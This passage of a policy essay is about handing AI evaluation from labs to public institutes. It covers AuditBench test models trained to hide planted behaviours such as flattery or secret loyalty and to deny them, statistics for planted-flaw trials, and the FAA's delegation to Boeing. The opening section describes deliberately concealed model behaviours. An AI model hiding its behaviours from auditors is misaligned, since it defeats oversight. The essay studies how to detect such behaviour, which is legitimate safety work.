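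*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of test models. It contains 56 versions of an open model, each lightly retrained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to confess it. An AI agent with the best available tool identified the behaviour in 58% of its attempts, but its success rate was about 85% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and only about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. Two equally good teams of auditors could therefore get very different scores if an examiner gave one team mostly the first kind of model and the other mostly the second.

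The AuditBench models and their answers are public, so they suit practice better than exams. Some of the planted flaws may also be too faint to use. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and far more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If an examiner had used all 13 without this check, a team that found only the seven clear flaws would have scored 54%.

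### How many flaws a fair trial needs

Suppose an experienced team finds 18 of 20 planted flaws (90%) and the recipient finds 13 of a separate 20 (65%). With so few flaws, even a gap this large is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven between equally good teams. Together the teams missed nine of the 40 flaws. If those misses had fallen at random, the experienced team would have had two or fewer of them 6.4% of the time. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles that, giving a p-value of about 0.13, while researchers usually want less than 0.05.

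So the trial can't settle whether the teams differ, and it doesn't show that they are equally good. The experienced team's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, and the recipient's from 43% to 82%. Even if the true rates are 90% and 65%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 36% of the time.

Trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. The standard formula for the number of flaws each team needs is

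n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.775 × 0.225) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.65)² ≈ 43

where 0.775 is the average of the two success rates and 0.225 is the average rate of misses. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. With Fisher's test, which is more cautious than the formula assumes, each team would need about 50.

Even this trial is too lenient for deciding on a handover, because the recipient passes if no difference is found, and a small trial could miss a real one. It would be safer to require the recipient to show that it is nearly as good. If both teams find 90% of flaws, showing that the recipient is no more than ten percentage points worse takes about 110 flaws per team, at the same power and a one-sided 5% significance level.

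Repeated attempts on the same test model don't solve this. Bold and colleagues tested more than 8,000 pupils at the end of the Kenyan trial, but pupils in one school share teachers, so the number of schools limited what the researchers could learn. They calculate that they could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.26 standard deviations under either manager, more than the gain the charity achieved. If an auditor examines one model 16 times, the examiner learns a lot about that model's flaw but little about other flaws.

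### When there are too few test models

Nobody is likely to make 220 convincing test models for one handover. Making even 86 (two sets of 43) would be a large project if each had to be new, secret and checked.

The simplest way to reduce the number of models needed is to give both teams the same ones, with no contact between the teams. Differences in difficulty then affect both teams equally, and the examiner looks only at the flaws that one team found and the other missed. If the true detection rates are 90% and 65%, this takes roughly 30 to 45 models in total instead of 86. The lower figure applies if the experienced team finds everything that the recipient finds. Somebody outside the two teams has to plant the flaws, so the lab's own testers cannot be both the examiner and the comparison team.

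The examiner can also plant faults in the test set-up instead of the model. In the 2025 joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found signs of real faults, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts on a hacking benchmark and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which alone caused four failures in ten attempts. An examiner could make 50 faults like this in a few days by renaming files and breaking tools. These would test whether staff read the logs carefully, which is a large part of the job, but the exam would still need some deceptive models to test whether staff can catch them.

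Results can also build up over time. An institute given ten new test models with every major release would have been tested on 40 after four releases, perhaps within a year. Its staff and methods will have changed by then, so the total reflects its average ability over the year rather than its present ability. The referee should also fix the number of rounds in advance, because if the exam continues until the recipient passes, even a weak team will eventually pass by chance.

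With so few models, the reasons for the misses may be more useful than the count, and the referee can look for them in the recipient's notes on the seven flaws it missed. If five of them were visible only after retraining and the team never tried that, a month of practice may fix most of the problem. If the team saw the evidence each time and dismissed it, it probably needs more experienced people. Avahan's readiness scale was also more useful as a checklist than as a score.

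A recipient with 13 out of 20 can be judged separately on each kind of work. It could take sole charge of subjects where its parallel runs have gone well, and keep a second team on audits for hidden behaviour through the next two models. That extension needs a fixed end, with a decision made then even if the numbers are still too small to be conclusive. Otherwise a lab that wants to keep the work could always ask for another trial.

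## How to tell when a handover exists only on paper

Parallel runs and planted flaws take a lot of work, so a government will use them only occasionally. Between these checks, a testing institute can lose its best people or fall behind the newest models while still publishing its reports on time. Research on weak governments helps explain how a handover that exists only on paper can last for years.

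### The look of a capable institution

Donors have spent billions of dollars helping poorer countries run their governments better, often with little result. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, partly blame isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution copies the outward form of a capable one, such as its laws and departments, and the form hides the fact that it can't do the work. Donors encourage this when they reward the form. *Fragile states stuck in a capability trap*, a related paper for aid practitioners, criticizes the usual approach to development for counting a change in the law as a success.

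Andrews gives budget reform in Africa as an example. Donors helped many governments adopt modern budget laws and procedures, but the way officials handled money improved much less.

The other habit is premature load bearing, giving a new system more work than it can handle. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps*, argue that the strain can weaken the system or make it collapse. Mimicry makes this more likely, because an institution that looks ready gets the full workload. The Afghan Air Force had filled nearly all its maintenance posts when the contractors who actually maintained its Black Hawks left. Kenya's education ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers before the trial of its own programme had produced any results. Wood (2011), in *Isomorphic mimicry*, a mostly admiring review, concludes from this work that the quality of government very rarely improves quickly.

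The main criticism is that mimicry can benefit the mimic. Public Finance Focus' *Development* (2012) gives the example of an edible butterfly that predators avoid because it looks like an inedible one. ODI, a London think tank, adds that sociologists first applied the idea to individual organisations, and that Pritchett and his colleagues extended it to whole states and made it sound purely harmful. A government that copies foreign institutions to keep its aid may be acting sensibly.

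This is a fair point, and it applies to AI. A new institute with ten evaluators may have to look like AISI before it can attract the staff and money to do similar work. But if looking like AISI is rewarded by itself, people inside the institute have little reason to build the ability, so someone outside has to check whether they did. Mimicry is also too easy to diagnose in hindsight, since almost any failed reform can look like it. To be useful, the idea needs signs that people can see before a reform fails.

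### How Boeing came to approve its own work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was a capable institution that came to depend on the company it regulated. It must approve every new American aircraft design before airlines can use it. Its staff can't check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to qualified people in the industry. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

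In 2005 the FAA created a system for authorising whole companies, and it finished introducing it in 2009. The system let Boeing choose and manage the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers stood between these employees and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists had been getting too many questions.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), it ended up delegating most of the tasks involved in approving the 737 MAX. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

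The tasks that moved included safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings from that sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

### What the FAA no longer knew

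People who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to check it. An international panel of regulators thought the FAA's engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge the 737 MAX because they had been so little involved in it. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff. Twenty-four were engineers, only six of them senior, and each engineer oversaw more than 60 Boeing representatives. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

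The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA knew something about MCAS. But separate groups each received only fragments of the information, and nobody put them together. The review panel believed that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a further analysis, which would probably have exposed the danger.

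Several of Boeing's representatives knew about a simulator test in which one of the company's test pilots took over ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's design assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. The representatives didn't tell the FAA about the test, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

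The evidence that the FAA had lost expertise is mostly testimony. In a survey of its safety staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons", but only a quarter of the staff replied. Democratic staff wrote the House report, so its findings need support from other sources. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, provides some. It concluded that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system didn't make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

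An inquiry ordered by the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced even the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots of the repaired aircraft react to an MCAS failure.

### The defence of delegation

Aviation regulators worldwide delegate certification work to manufacturers, whose engineers know their aircraft better than any official can. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. The international panel did not recommend against delegation in general, and the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The amount of delegation was not unusual either, since four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

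The safety record gives the argument less support than it seems to, because most aircraft flying in those years had designs that the FAA had approved under the older system. But the 94% figure does suggest that the share of delegated work was not the main problem. The FAA gave up the tasks it needed to understand what was new about the aircraft. A public AI institute can't repeat everything a lab does either, but it should keep the tests of new abilities and new safeguards for itself, along with enough routine work to keep its staff in practice.

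### What the reform changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot. The FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The Act protects these employees' right to speak to the agency directly and forbids managers to interfere with them. The FAA can't delegate work on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

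These rules deal fairly directly with what went wrong, but two months later the inspector general still doubted that the FAA could spot the next serious risk at Boeing. The inspector general's website still lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing designs. That rule let Boeing treat the 737 MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

The FAA now seems to do more of the important work. In August 2026 it approved a smaller version, the 737 MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and the alerts pilots see.

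Meanwhile, the FAA has returned a different task to Boeing, that of issuing the airworthiness certificate each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the two issued them in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) argued would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The FAA (2026) reported that eight months of results were comparable whoever issued the certificates, and Boeing took over again on 20 July 2026.

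This was a sensible way to return a task, and close to the parallel running that an AI institute would need. Its one weakness is that Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the weeks, and Boeing had a strong reason to do well because it needs the regulator's trust to raise production (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). The results over the next few years will be better evidence.

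### A deadline that the government can miss

Under OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, the handover could exist only on paper from the start, because a developer could release its model whenever the Commerce Department's testing centre missed the deadline for evaluating it.

In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan (2026) points out that the blueprint's testing requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest. The blueprint doesn't include a power to block releases. It relies instead on publishing the centre's findings and holding the developer liable for severe harm, and Khan notes that neither would undo a catastrophe.

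OpenAI would add new duties gradually and make testing compulsory only once the centre is ready. That protects the centre at the start, but less so two years later, when there may be more models to test and each may take longer.

In a made-up example, a centre has 16 evaluators, about as many as the American centre could afford on its 2026 appropriation. A full evaluation takes four people 30 days, which is also the legal limit, so the centre can test four models at once. If five labs each finish a model in the same month, the centre could avoid the embarrassment of letting one go out untested by spreading its staff across all five and dropping a fifth of the planned tests for each, and it probably would. Every report would still be on time, so the annual figures would not show the dropped tests.

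Khan suggests either giving the centre enough money to keep up or replacing the automatic release with a time-limited extension. In the example, the fifth evaluation needs 120 person-days of work. After finishing the other four, the whole team could do it in about a week if the work divided perfectly. If only four people could usefully work on it, it would take a month. A single 30-day extension would therefore be enough, and it wouldn't let an understaffed office hold up a model forever. Khan accepts that there is real value in keeping one government office from deciding what people may release, and a limited extension would preserve most of that value.

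More time won't help if the labs control what the centre measures. OpenAI wants the centre to work with developers and others on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, using figures that the labs supply. Khan argues that a neutral law is in practice an industry regime if industry writes the benchmarks. The labs know the most about this, so the centre should involve them, but it should publish its methods, have outsiders check them, and make the final choice itself.

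OpenAI wants Congress to override the state laws, which could happen in a day, but Khan expects the federal tests to take years to build. If the state laws ended before the tests were ready, there would be a period with neither. It would be safer for each state rule to lapse only when the federal centre has shown it can do the equivalent job.

The power to block releases, which Anthropic prefers, wouldn't solve all of these problems either. The FAA could have refused to approve the 737 MAX, but it didn't know enough to object.

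### Signs and the records that reveal them

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so one alone is reason to look more closely, and several together are reason to act.

| Sign | Record that would reveal it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only repeat the lab's results | The institute's own test logs, next to the lab's report | The lab's tests were thorough |
| The lab has never disputed a finding | Draft reports and the lab's written comments | The lab accepts fair criticism |
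| The institute can't change its tests | The software's history, showing who wrote each change | The tests are new and still work |
| Deadlines hold because the scope shrinks | The test plan from the first day, next to the final report | The model was a minor update |
| Important tasks move back to the lab | A dated list of who does each task | The task has become routine |
| Most findings concern paperwork | All findings, sorted by how much harm they could cause | The lab has fixed the serious problems |

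The last two come from aviation. A list of tasks would have shown that the number left to the FAA fell from 59 to 12 in three years. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's checks on companies with delegated powers often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, that had no direct link to safety.

A lack of disputes is the easiest sign to misread, because a capable institute can also go many reports without one. If a lab objected to an average of one in five of the institute's reports, there would still be an 11% chance of no objections in ten reports, and it would take 14 reports for that chance to fall below 5%. A lab may also accept a finding that was new to it, as Anthropic has with some of AISI's. Counting the findings that were new to the lab is more useful, and the draft reports and comments would show those too.

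The change history of the test software is harder to misread. If the institute's own staff haven't substantially changed any test through two generations of models, they probably can't. Comparing test plans with final reports is also fairly reliable, provided the institute gives each plan to someone outside it before testing starts. Otherwise staff can quietly rewrite the plan to match what they managed to do.

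Somebody independent of both the institute and the lab, such as a national audit office with one or two technical advisers, should collect these records once a year. An institute that knew the signs could fake some of them, for example by staging a minor dispute with a lab, so the auditors should read a few reports in full as well as counting the signs. They also need access to unpublished work. When the American testing centre stopped publishing its assessments, outsiders could no longer check for most of these signs.

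### What to do about them

Finding the signs is not enough, so a handover agreement should say in advance what happens when an audit finds problems. The inspector general criticised the FAA's system of delegation as early as 2011. In February 2017 three unions warned that the FAA's plan to rely more on checks after approval was "a fundamentally flawed concept". The unions had jobs to protect, but they were largely right, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX the next month.

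The quickest remedy is to cut the institute's mandate to what it can do properly. In the example with 16 evaluators, the institute could test all five models for hacking and biological risks and stop reporting on loss of control until it had more staff. This may drop as many tests as the quiet narrowing described above, but the institute announces the cut, so nobody mistakes an untested risk for a small one, and a government can ask METR or another country's institute to cover the gap. Politicians will dislike admitting that a risk has no official tester, which is probably why they rarely cut a mandate.

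Outside help is the right remedy when the institute lacks a particular skill. If its staff can't change their tests, two experienced engineers working beside them for six months may fix the problem. The engineers shouldn't come from a lab whose models the institute is testing, unless nobody else has the skill. The agreement should name the task that the staff must be able to do alone by the end. Otherwise the engineers will do the work themselves, and the reports will improve without the staff having learned the skill.

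Delaying the exit makes sense when the institute is improving but isn't ready. The lab, or whoever else is providing the extra help, stays on until the institute passes a named test, such as a parallel run on the next major model. A lab that wants to keep control benefits from a delay, so it shouldn't be able to ask for one, and it should still have to give access during the delay. One delay is reasonable, but if the institute fails again, the government should consider giving that part of the work to a different institution.

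A government may have to take a task back after the handover. The FAA withdrew Boeing's right to issue certificates for the 737 MAX and returned it seven years later. It could do this because its own inspectors were still able to do the job in the meantime. A government that closes its fallback team on the day of the handover loses that option.
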